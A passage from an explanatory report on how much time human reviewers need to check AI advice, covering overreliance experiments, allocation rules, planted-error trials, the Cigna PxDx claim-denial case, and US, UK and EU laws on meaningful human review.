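That limit is sensitive to the guess. If agreement with correct advice fell by 5 points instead of 2, extra time would help only when p was below 0.79. A team using the rule therefore has to measure both how often its reviewers abandon correct advice and how often they catch incorrect advice.

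### The rule in practice

In the larger experiment, people had a reason to disagree with the AI because they were given ten facts about each student, while the model was given only seven. Each of the 479 participants judged 40 students, and the AI had low confidence (a probability below 75% for its own answer) for half of them.

| Group | Time per student | Correct, all students | Correct, AI wrong and unsure |
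|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 17.5 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Allocation rule | 10 if AI confident, 25 if unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule with the reason shown | The same | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The rule did not raise overall accuracy. It helped on the AI's low-confidence errors only when a label also explained the timing by showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high. People who saw the label did significantly better on those errors than the other groups with AI (p = 0.003).

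No group saw the label with equal times, so the label might account for the whole improvement. With the timing change alone, accuracy on these errors rose from 36.4% to 37.5%, which could easily be chance. Even together, the extra time and the label undid only part of the harm of seeing a wrong answer. People without AI, who also had 25 seconds on these cases, scored 18 points higher than people who had the rule, the label and the wrong advice.

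The reported figures imply that the AI was wrong and unsure on about 10 of the 40 students. A gain of 7.4 points on a quarter of the cases should add nearly 2 points overall, but the group that saw the reason was only 0.4 points ahead of the constant-time group. Worse results on the other students seem to have offset some of the gain, although differences this small may be noise.

### Confident errors and unintended signals

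The rule lost accuracy on high-confidence cases. People under the unexplained rule agreed with the AI on 84% of these, compared with 88% under constant time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these people had come to distrust the AI. The long periods all came with doubtful advice, so people spent most of their time on the AI's weakest work. Showing people the reason for the timing reduced this effect.

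Variable timing could also mislead people in the other direction. A reviewer who notices that some cases close after 10 seconds and others stay open for 25 may start to treat a short limit as a sign that the advice is safe. She would then look least carefully at the cases where she already has the least time. Since people will draw conclusions from the timing anyway, the screen should state the reason for each time limit.

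That reason has to be accurate, so the system's stated confidence must be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. In the student experiment, the AI's stated confidence was at least 75% on the high-confidence cases, but it was right on only 70% of them.

Even a well-calibrated system makes confident errors, and under the rule reviewers spend the least time on them. Suppose an AI is confident about 800 of 1,000 cases and right on 95% of them, and unsure about the other 200 and right on 70%. It makes 40 confident errors and 60 unsure ones, so reviewers hurry through 40% of its mistakes. If a change in the incoming cases lowers its accuracy on the confident group to 90% without lowering its confidence, the cases reviewed quickly will contain 80 errors and those reviewed slowly will contain 60.

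More time would not have helped people correct most of the AI's confident errors in the student experiment. People working without AI got only 29.8% of those cases right, compared with 61.8% of the cases where the AI was wrong but unsure, so people tended to misjudge the same students that the AI confidently misjudged. This partly supports the rule. But a radiologist might easily see a tumour that the software confidently missed because of an unusual scanner, and she could not tell from the software's confidence which situation she was in.

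One safeguard is to give the full time to a random sample of confident cases. Slowing 5% of the 800 by 15 seconds each adds 10 minutes in total. Reviewers could no longer take a long period as proof that the advice is doubtful, and the team would find out how many confident errors it has been missing.

### Where a person can change the outcome

When an AI is uncertain, asking a person doesn't always help. If a doctor's software can't distinguish between two infections that are treated with the same antibiotic, more time on the diagnosis won't change the treatment. If a decision depends on a document that neither the software nor the reviewer has, more time won't improve the reviewer's guess.

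*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tests a ranking based on this distinction. The ranking selects the cases in which a person's input is most likely to lead to a better action, when there are only enough reviewers for 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of cases. The paper compares it with a simpler ranking that selects the cases closest to the point where the best action changes. The new ranking was better at every level of review in one setting and led or tied at most levels in another. It had no consistent advantage in a third setting, which served as a negative control. The simpler ranking was hard to beat when the few cases worth reviewing were already close to where the best action changes, so a team could reasonably start with it.

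The same reasoning applies within a single case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) divides the review of a research paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence, and directs the reviewer to those where the AI is least certain. A language model may judge a paper's experimental design reliably but poorly judge whether the evidence supports the paper's claims, so ten seconds of the reviewer's time on the right aspect may be more useful than a minute spread over all ten.

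*Counting the Bandages* (2026), which studied reviews of drafts containing wrong figures, also shows the importance of looking in the right place. All 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, and the 16 errors that got through came from reviews that never looked at such a line. Reviews caught 89% of figures that belonged to another company, which left a visible duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of wrong figure. Extra seconds are therefore a rather imprecise way to catch errors, and the software should use them to point the reviewer to something she can check.

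### What 14 more seconds must buy

A small gain in accuracy can justify a slower design if errors are expensive. In the timed alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, judgment-first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than advice-first and scored 2 points higher. The break-even cost of an error is

extra seconds per case / gain in accuracy = 14 / 0.02 = 700 seconds

Over 50 cases, the slower design takes 700 more seconds and avoids one error. It is worthwhile only if avoiding that error matters more than saving 700 seconds, or nearly 12 minutes, of reviewer time. Many medical errors are far more serious than that loss of time, but a wrongly tagged photograph probably is not.

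The 2-point gap was not significant, so this example illustrates the method and does not give a figure to adopt. If the real gain is 1 point, the break-even point is 1,400 seconds. If there is no gain, the slower design is never worth the extra time.

The calculation also assumes that nobody is waiting. Suppose the three reviewers from the queueing example take 75 seconds per case, and the slower design raises this to 89. The earlier waiting-time formula then gives very different results for a quiet team and a busy one.

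| | 60 cases an hour | 120 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait at 75 seconds | 18 seconds | 2.1 minutes |
| Average wait at 89 seconds | 29 seconds | 44 minutes |
| Extra waiting per error avoided | 9 minutes | 35 hours |
| Break-even cost of an error | 709 seconds | About 2,800 seconds |

The last row assumes that one minute of waiting does as much harm as losing one second of reviewer time. Even with waiting weighted this lightly, errors must be four times as harmful for the busy team as for the other team before the slower design is worthwhile, although the design is equally accurate for both.

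A designer could have the software give fewer cases extra time when the queue is long. On a quiet day it might slow every case with an AI confidence below 90%, and on a busy day only those below 70%. The threshold needs a lower limit, though. Reviewers already check less when the queue grows, and if the threshold kept falling too, understaffing would lead to reviewers approving cases they hadn't read.

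### Adapting to the person

A pause that helps a reviewer who accepts every AI suggestion may only annoy one who already checks them all. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to match the help to both the case and the person in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses records of past decisions to learn which action works best in each situation, so the software doesn't have to experiment on people while they work.

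The researchers first collected decisions from 142 people, who chose the better of two sets of exercises for invented characters. A simulated AI gave no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button for requesting both. The software described each situation by the person's need for cognition, the type of question, whether the AI was right, and two measures of what the person knew. This gave 64 possible situations. After each decision it updated its estimate of how well that help worked:

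new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

Q is the estimated value of one kind of help in one situation, r is the reward for the decision, α sets the size of the update, and γ is the weight on future decisions. To maximise immediate accuracy, the researchers set γ to 0 and r to 1 for a correct answer. The method then amounts to keeping a running average of how often people were right with each kind of help in each situation, and choosing the kind with the highest average. The records held 3,408 decisions for 256 combinations of situation and help, or about 13 each, so some choices of help rested on very little data.

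In tests with 316 and 964 people, the resulting policy still produced significantly more correct answers than always showing a recommendation and explanation. In the larger test, people with a low need for cognition scored 77% with the policy, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

Most of the improvement came from withholding advice when the AI was wrong, which the software could do because the researchers had given it that information. They call this information the AI's "uncertainty", but they based it on whether the recommendation was correct, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) says in its news report on the now-published study that the system accounts for how confident the AI model is. Software using a real confidence score would miss some errors and withhold some good advice. The experiments therefore show how much a perfect warning of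 errors would help, and a working product should be expected to help less.

In their data, when advice was available on request, people with a high need for cognition clicked for it 52% of the time, and those with a low need only 21%. For many people in the second group, offering advice this way was almost the same as offering none. This protected them from wrong advice, but they also missed advice that was right.

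The policy for long-term learning was less successful. People with a low need for cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy policy in the smaller test, but not in the larger one. In the larger test, explanations without recommendations helped this group learn more than recommendations with explanations did, but the group also followed wrong advice more often. An explanation that hints at the wrong answer can mislead people even when they are thinking hard.

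### Finding out who relies too much

Questionnaires don't reliably identify people who overrely on AI. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) returned to the alien puzzles and used planted errors instead. In a first experiment with 147 people, responses to two planted errors identified with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the more reliant half. Easy puzzles worked best because most people make mistakes on hard ones. The researchers measured overreliance during the same ten minutes in which the planted errors appeared, so predicting later behaviour may be harder.

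In a second experiment, 526 people each saw two planted errors in about the first six minutes, then worked under one of four policies. The personalised policy showed heavy reliers the advice first when the AI was certain and hid it when the AI was uncertain. It almost always showed lighter reliers the advice first. Scores in the table are percentage points above or below the AI's own score.

| Policy | Heavy reliers | Lighter reliers |
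|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +3, in 33 seconds | +5, in 51 seconds |
| Meant for the other group | −3, in 38 seconds | +8, in 40 seconds |
| Always advice-first | −3, in 31 seconds | +9, in 44 seconds |
| Random mix | −10, in 39 seconds | +9, in 49 seconds |

Personalising significantly helped heavy reliers but did not significantly improve accuracy across all participants (p = 0.11). Lighter reliers gained nothing and were about 7 seconds slower than with advice-first. A team might therefore do best to change the help only for heavy reliers, though nobody has tested this. The researchers again assumed that the AI was uncertain exactly when it was wrong, so hiding its uncertain advice meant hiding its wrong answers.

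The people who relied less on the AI seem to have been slower because of habits they formed early. Those who saw a random mix of designs throughout learned to check the AI's answer and followed only 18% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 41% for those who switched to the personalised policy after six minutes. Some of the people who switched copied the AI, while others ignored it and took much longer. In the earlier experiment, where everyone had a random mix for ten minutes before any change, the people who relied less on the AI had learned to check it under every policy. New staff may therefore need a stable period in which checking is useful before the software starts adapting to them.

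Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, skip the separate test. Their tool, Modiste, tries different forms of support with each person and moves towards the ones that work. It needs feedback on the quality of each decision, which is easy to get in a quiz but slow to arrive in medicine. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, object that this approach assumes people respond to a form of support in the same way over time, even though their trust in the AI changes with experience.

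Srinivasan and Thomason adapted the software to that changing trust. People answered each question alone, saw a simulated AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors doing a diagnosis task switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

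One study tested two delays on lay people answering science questions, with 30 people in each group. If a person's trust was above 8, the software showed the advice and made them wait 10 seconds before answering. If trust was below 5, it showed an "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds before the advice. The pause after the advice reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, but the thinking message, which was false, did not help.

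This is better evidence for a forced wait than the meal experiment provided, because it tested the wait separately. But people had already recorded their own answers, so they had something to compare the advice with. The wait might have less effect if people saw the advice first.

The practical obstacle is measuring trust. Few reviewers would want to rate their trust after every case, and hardly any learn immediately whether they were right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's past interactions with the AI, using four simple formulas and a trained model. The best estimates correlated only moderately with the reported ratings (about 0.5) and were poor at detecting the moments of high or low trust when the software should step in.

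### An alert, a scan and a claim

Choosing a pace is easier with a particular task in mind. The table describes typical versions of three tasks, and local conditions could change any entry.

| | Sepsis alert | Screening mammogram | Benefits claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Minutes to hours | Days | Weeks |
| Worst error | Leaving a dangerous infection untreated | Missing a cancer | Refusing an eligible family |
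| Can someone undo it? | Often not | Perhaps at the next screening | On appeal, if the family appeals |
| AI reliability | Many false alarms | High, with rare confident misses | Varies by type of claim |
| Suggested pace | At once, with a quick first step | Extra time on doubtful scans, and a minimum for all | Quick approvals, slow refusals |

A sepsis alert warns hospital staff that a patient's infection may be turning life-threatening. If only one alert in five is right, the accuracy formula favours careful checking, but the deadline leaves little time for it. Staff can resolve this by dividing the decision. The nurse can order a blood test within seconds, because an unnecessary test does little harm, and the doctor can take longer over treatment while waiting for the result. The alert should appear immediately with a reason the nurse can check at the bedside, such as a rising heart rate.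 Requiring staff to give their own answer first, or forcing them to pause, would use up time the patient may not have. If nobody responds within a few minutes, the software should contact a named colleague.

The allocation rule suits mammograms better. Suppose the AI is confident about 900 scans in 1,000 and unsure about 100. Radiologists reading quickly would miss one cancer in the confident group and two in the unsure group, and 15 more seconds per scan would catch a fifth of those. For the unsure group, the extra time totals 25 minutes and finds 0.4 cancers, or about one per extra hour. Finding one in the confident group takes nearly 19 extra hours, so the unsure scans should come first. But finding a cancer early may still be worth 19 hours, so a clinic with spare capacity might slow down for both groups. A clinic without it should at least set a minimum reading time and ask radiologists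 to judge a random sample of the scans the AI considers normal before seeing its assessment.

For benefits claims, the pace should depend more on whether the software recommends approval or refusal than on how confident it is. A wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay rent, and some families will not appeal, whereas the agency may recover some of the public money lost to a wrong approval. When the software recommends refusal, the caseworker should record her own judgment first, with no countdown, and the screen should then take her to the part in dispute, such as one month's income. She can approve most other claims quickly, which also shortens the queue.

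Some agencies will want to let the software approve claims by itself. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a framework for a similar choice about suspicious payments. The software decides only in risk-score ranges where recent, randomly chosen audits support this, and analysts decide the rest. Random selection matters because past decisions affect which mistakes people discover. For example, an agency hears about a wrong refusal if the family appeals, but may never hear about a wrong approval.

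The number of audits depends on the error rate that the agency can accept. If a share q of approvals is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n independent audits is

(1 − q)^n ≈ e^(−qn)

which falls to 5% when n is about 3 / q. *Counting the Bandages* recommends this number before anyone decides that work needs no review. An agency that can accept one wrong approval in 100 needs about 300 audits without an error. After 140, it could say only that the rate is probably below 2.1%. The audits also have to cover the same kind of claim, because 300 correct decisions about pensioners reveal little about people whose income changes every month.

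## Testing the pace and checking it in use

The formulas for choosing a pace need numbers that a team can get only from its own reviewers, such as how often they abandon correct advice when they have longer to think. Published experiments are a poor substitute. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. By their count, changes meant to improve reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. A change of pace that sounds sensible could therefore make decisions worse, so a team should compare it with the current pace before adopting it.

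### Comparing two paces

Suppose a review tool shows its advice with the case, and the team wants to know whether asking reviewers for their own answer first would work better. Both versions have to give the same advice on the same case, or the trial will measure the effect of the advice as well as the pace. The simplest way to ensure this is to run the model once on each case, store its answer and explanation, and allow no updates until the trial ends.

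The team can randomise by case or by reviewer. If the software picks a version at random whenever a case opens, every reviewer uses both, and differences between careful and careless reviewers largely cancel out. But habits can carry over from one version to the other, as when participants in the alien-treatment study kept hurrying after the timer was removed, and mixing versions can itself increase overreliance. Giving each reviewer a single version avoids both problems but requires far more reviewers. As a compromise, each reviewer could switch versions weekly, in random order, and the team could discard data from the first day after each switch.

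Randomising by case can't show how each version affects queue length, because cases from both versions wait in the same queue. Suppose the three reviewers who receive 120 cases an hour take 75 seconds per case with the current version and 90 with the new one. With half the cases on each, the average is 82.5 seconds, utilisation is 0.92, and a case waits about 5 minutes whichever version it gets. The trial would show no difference in waiting, but if the team used the slower version for everything, utilisation would reach 1.00 and the queue would keep growing. To compare queues, the team has to either use one version for all cases for days at a time or calculate the waits from the measured review times.

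The time recorded for each case should run from its opening to the final answer and include any later corrections. To measure workload, reviewers can fill in the NASA-TLX at the end of each week, and the team can compare its six scales separately.

Accuracy takes the most work to measure, because somebody who doesn't know which version the reviewer used has to establish the right answer to each case. Re-examining only the cases where the reviewer and the AI disagreed would miss all the wrong advice that reviewers accepted, which is what overreliance measures. If checking every case is too much work, the team can check only a random sample of the agreements and scale up the result.

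The trial also has to report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose that, on yes-or-no decisions, asking users for a first answer cuts overreliance from 59% to 44% but lowers accuracy from 95% to 93% when the advice is right. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the drop in overreliance adds 0.75 points to overall accuracy, while the lower accuracy on right advice removes 1.9. A team that measured only overreliance would therefore choose the version that leads to more mistakes.

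### How many cases a trial needs

The figures of 59% and 44% are the overreliance rates for advice-first and judgment-first in the timed alien experiment. To tell two such rates apart, each version (or "arm") of the trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions don't differ. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 0.59 and 0.44, n is about 170.

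Only cases with wrong advice count towards the 170. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, each arm needs about 3,400 cases, or 6,800 in all. The three reviewers would finish these in eight working days, while a clinic that reads 100 scans a week would need 16 months. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more cases. If the new version lowered overreliance only to 51.5%, half the original improvement, each arm would need about 13,700.

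The same trial would have about 3,230 cases with correct advice in each arm. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% takes about 2,200 of them, so the rare cases with wrong advice usually determine how large the trial must be.

These numbers assume that every case is independent, which is untrue when cases share reviewers. Some people overrely far more than others, and a second case from the same person adds less information than a case from somebody new. If the team assigns whole reviewers to one version, it has to multiply the sample by

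1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of wrong-advice cases per reviewer and r is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people. The table takes r as 0.1, which is an assumption. A pilot would give a better value.

| Wrong-advice cases per reviewer | Multiply by | Reviewers per arm | All cases per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 48 | 4,800 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 33 | 6,500 |
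| 20 | 2.9 | 25 | 9,900 |

This design needs at least 17 reviewers per arm, however many cases each person reviews. A team of three has to randomise by case or by week instead and accept some carry-over.

### Planted errors

Planted errors, the deliberately wrong advice that researchers used in the student and alien experiments, save the cost of establishing the right answer, because the team already knows it. They also shrink the trial:

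| Share of cases with wrong advice | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| 5% (no planted errors) | 3,400 |
| 10% | 1,700 |
| 20% | 850 |
| 40% | 425 |

The option in the last row has a drawback, because people search differently when there is more to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images resembling airport baggage, without any AI. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers who meet wrong advice in two cases out of five will probably be more alert than they would be at work, so the trial could make both versions look safer than they are. Reviewers may also learn from frequent errors to distrust the AI, which would make them less accurate when it is right.

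The kind of error matters too. Reversing a correct answer is easy but can produce mistakes that no real system would make. It is better to use past cases that the same AI got wrong and whose outcomes are now known, provided the reviewers have not seen them.

Planting wrong advice in a live case can also endanger the person whose case it is. If a reviewer accepts the advice, the software has to stop the decision and tell her before anything happens. Using old cases in a separate session removes the danger, although people may be more careful, or less, when they know that nobody's treatment depends on them. Airport security uses a version of the live method, in which software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags and tells the screener afterwards. Reviewers should know that some cases contain planted errors, but not which ones. If managers use the results to punish individuals,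 staff will have a good reason to warn one another about the planted cases.

After the trial, planted errors can continue at a low rate in ordinary work. If one case in 100 contains a planted error, the team of three will see about nine a day, or 190 a month. If they catch 70% of the month's planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 63% and 77%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious decline.

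### Signs of a bad pace

The evidence a team sees day to day is mostly less direct. Each common warning sign can have an innocent explanation, and a different check for each sign can help the team tell whether there is a problem.

| Sign | What it may mean | What else could explain it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short dwell times | Reviewers accept advice unread | Easy cases, repeated alerts, or a view formed before the advice appeared | Planted errors, and whether the reviewer opened the file |
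| Near-total agreement | Reviewers copy the AI | An accurate AI, or a mistake that people and the AI share | A second review of random cases without the AI |
| Growing queues | The review takes too long | More arrivals, harder cases, absent staff or a slow server | Arrivals and seconds per case, by type |
| Overrides late in a shift | Tired reviewers reject good advice | Hard cases saved for the end, or a different evening caseload | Case order assigned at random |

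Agreement says more than it first seems to if the team knows how often the AI is right. Reviewers can agree with correct advice at most every time, so any agreement beyond the AI's accuracy must come from accepting wrong advice. That gives a minimum:

overreliance ≥ (agreement − AI accuracy) / (1 − AI accuracy)

If reviewers agree with 99% of the recommendations of an AI that is right 95% of the time, they are following at least 80% of its wrong advice. At 96% agreement, the minimum is 20%. At 95% or below, the minimum is zero, and reviewers who catch every error can have the same agreement rate as reviewers who reject a few recommendations at random. The AI's accuracy must be measured over the same period and on the same kinds of case, because using an old test score would make the calculation meaningless.

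Dwell time is weaker evidence. In a judgment-first design, a radiologist may examine a scan carefully for three minutes, then spend only two seconds on the AI's advice because it agrees with her. A long dwell time doesn't prove care either. Penalizing people for misjudging hotel reviews made them slower but hardly more accurate.

A team can tell from a log that a reviewer did not read a ten-page file if she never opened it or had it open for only two seconds. When the times are plausible, the team can compare how long reviewers spent on the planted errors they caught with how long they spent on those they missed. If the two sets of times overlap heavily, dwell time gives the team almost no information about whether reviewers are catching errors. Setting a minimum time would make it even less informative, since a reviewer can keep a case open for the required 30 seconds without reading it.

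### Complacency in long shifts

Overrides that become rarer as a shift goes on may be a worse sign than overrides that cluster at the end. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about automation complacency, in which bored workers stop noticing the mistakes of a model that is usually right. The rarity of mistakes helps explain this. A reviewer who handles 300 cases a day from an AI that errs once in 200 will encounter one or two mistakes a day. If she catches half of them, on many days checking will bring no benefit she can see.

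It is less certain that people get worse over a shift. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (2016), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested this without AI in English breast screening, where two readers examine each woman's scans. For half the batches, the second reader worked through the scans in the opposite order to the first, so that any lapse late in the batch would affect different women. Among almost 1.2 million women, the pairs found cancer in 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, which was not a significant difference. The batches averaged only about 32 women, so the results could still differ over a full shift, or in work where the AI has already given an answer.

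A team can check whether its own reviewers catch fewer errors later in a shift by planting errors at random points. To tell a 75% catch rate in the first half of the shift from 60% in the second, it needs about 150 planted errors in each half. At nine a day, the team of three would have enough in about seven weeks. Random case order is essential because reviewers who choose their own cases often leave the difficult ones until last, and would then make more mistakes late in the shift even if they weren't tired.

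If catch rates fall, the obvious remedies are shorter sessions or a change of task, ideally at a breakpoint. A compulsory wait late in the shift would make the shift longer, and a tired person may not use the extra time.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Some organisations measure review speed and treat high speed as good performance. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal documents, doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system, called PxDx, flagged claims that didn't match a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

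Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At 5 minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for nearly 80 doctors. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped develop the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every refusal manually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

An average over batches can't show how long a doctor looked at any particular claim. Former employees gave more damaging evidence when they said that doctors signed without seeing the patient's records. If that is right, spending longer on each claim would not have helped, because the doctors had nothing on which to base a disagreement.

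Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anybody care, though a refusal could still leave the patient with the bill.

Cigna's managers had the data to notice a problem. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, and one doctor had refused 121,000 claims in two months. A separate article, reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation that campaigns for public health insurance, describes how a Cigna medical director named Day was pressured to work faster or risk losing her job. Day said the files she received increasingly contained errors that could lead to wrongful refusals.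 Correcting such errors takes time, which lowers a doctor's ranking on a scorecard that counts only speed.

Appeals would not have revealed the error rate either. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. If 20% of refusals were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, all successfully, the company would reverse 1% of its refusals and could mistake that for its error rate. Even a successful appeal can be slow. The patient in ProPublica's account, himself a doctor, lost his first appeal over a $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it was justified.

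Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, the algorithm had not evaluated their cases, Courthouse News reported. He also dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

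The court did not decide in that order whether the reviews were adequate. The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026, and both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

### What the law requires of review time

None of the main laws on human review of AI sets a minimum review time, but Colorado's comes closest to addressing time directly. It covers automated tools that influence important decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules for it on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes these rules and discusses them for employers.

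The adopted rules presume that an AI's score, ranking or recommendation of a job applicant materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer then has to explain any rejection and offer a human review. It can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker analysed substantial other information, had the authority and expertise to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary". Evidence that the employer has made a decision contrary to the AI's output also counts.

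The phrase "reasonably necessary" sets no figure, so an employer has to work one out and defend it. The best starting point is probably how long its own reviewers take without AI. If they take a median of 4 minutes without it and the log shows 20 seconds with it, the employer will have trouble showing that they had enough time for an independent analysis. A judgment-first design would help by recording the reviewer's own view. Counting disagreements with the AI is a cruder test, because reviewers should rarely disagree with an accurate tool. An employer that rewarded overrides to look independent would encourage mistakes.

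A rejected applicant who asks for a human review must get a confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45, and AI may not assist the reviewer. The 45-day deadline limits how long the request can wait but doesn't set how carefully anyone must read it. It also affects staffing, since reviews without AI tend to take longer.

According to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), the statute requires that the reviewer have training and the power to change the decision, consider the relevant available evidence, and not simply default to the AI's output. The right to this review applies only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". An August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), listed what a business should weigh, including the harm done, whether it is reversible, and the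 cost of the review. The break-even calculation for a slower pace uses much the same quantities.

The draft also shows that a proper review can be short. In one of its examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and need not re-examine the underlying evidence. In another, a tenant loses a lease because the software had no record that an investigation had cleared them of rule violations, and the reviewer must consider that new evidence. For each review, the draft required a record of the evidence available and the written reasons for the decision, as well as timestamps, which would mean little on their own.

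It isn't clear how strictly Colorado will enforce any of this. According to Staney, the rules were adopted but not yet final in early December 2026, and a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and businesses have 60 days to correct a violation. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement doesn't bind future decisions or define those violations.

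California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but there human review can keep a business outside the rules. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid this, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer with no time for that analysis would fail the test, so an overloaded queue could bring a business under rules it thought it had avoided.

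The UK makes a similar distinction. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it, and significant decisions of this kind require extra safeguards. In its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says reviewers should actively weigh the AI's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. A high rate of agreement is therefore a reason to look for evidence of assessment, though it isn't a violation in itself.

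Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

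Neither article mentions review time or caseloads. A hospital could buy a system with every override control that Article 14 requires and still give its radiologists too many scans to have time to use those controls. Regulators and courts will have to settle whether "necessary support" includes enough time to disagree.
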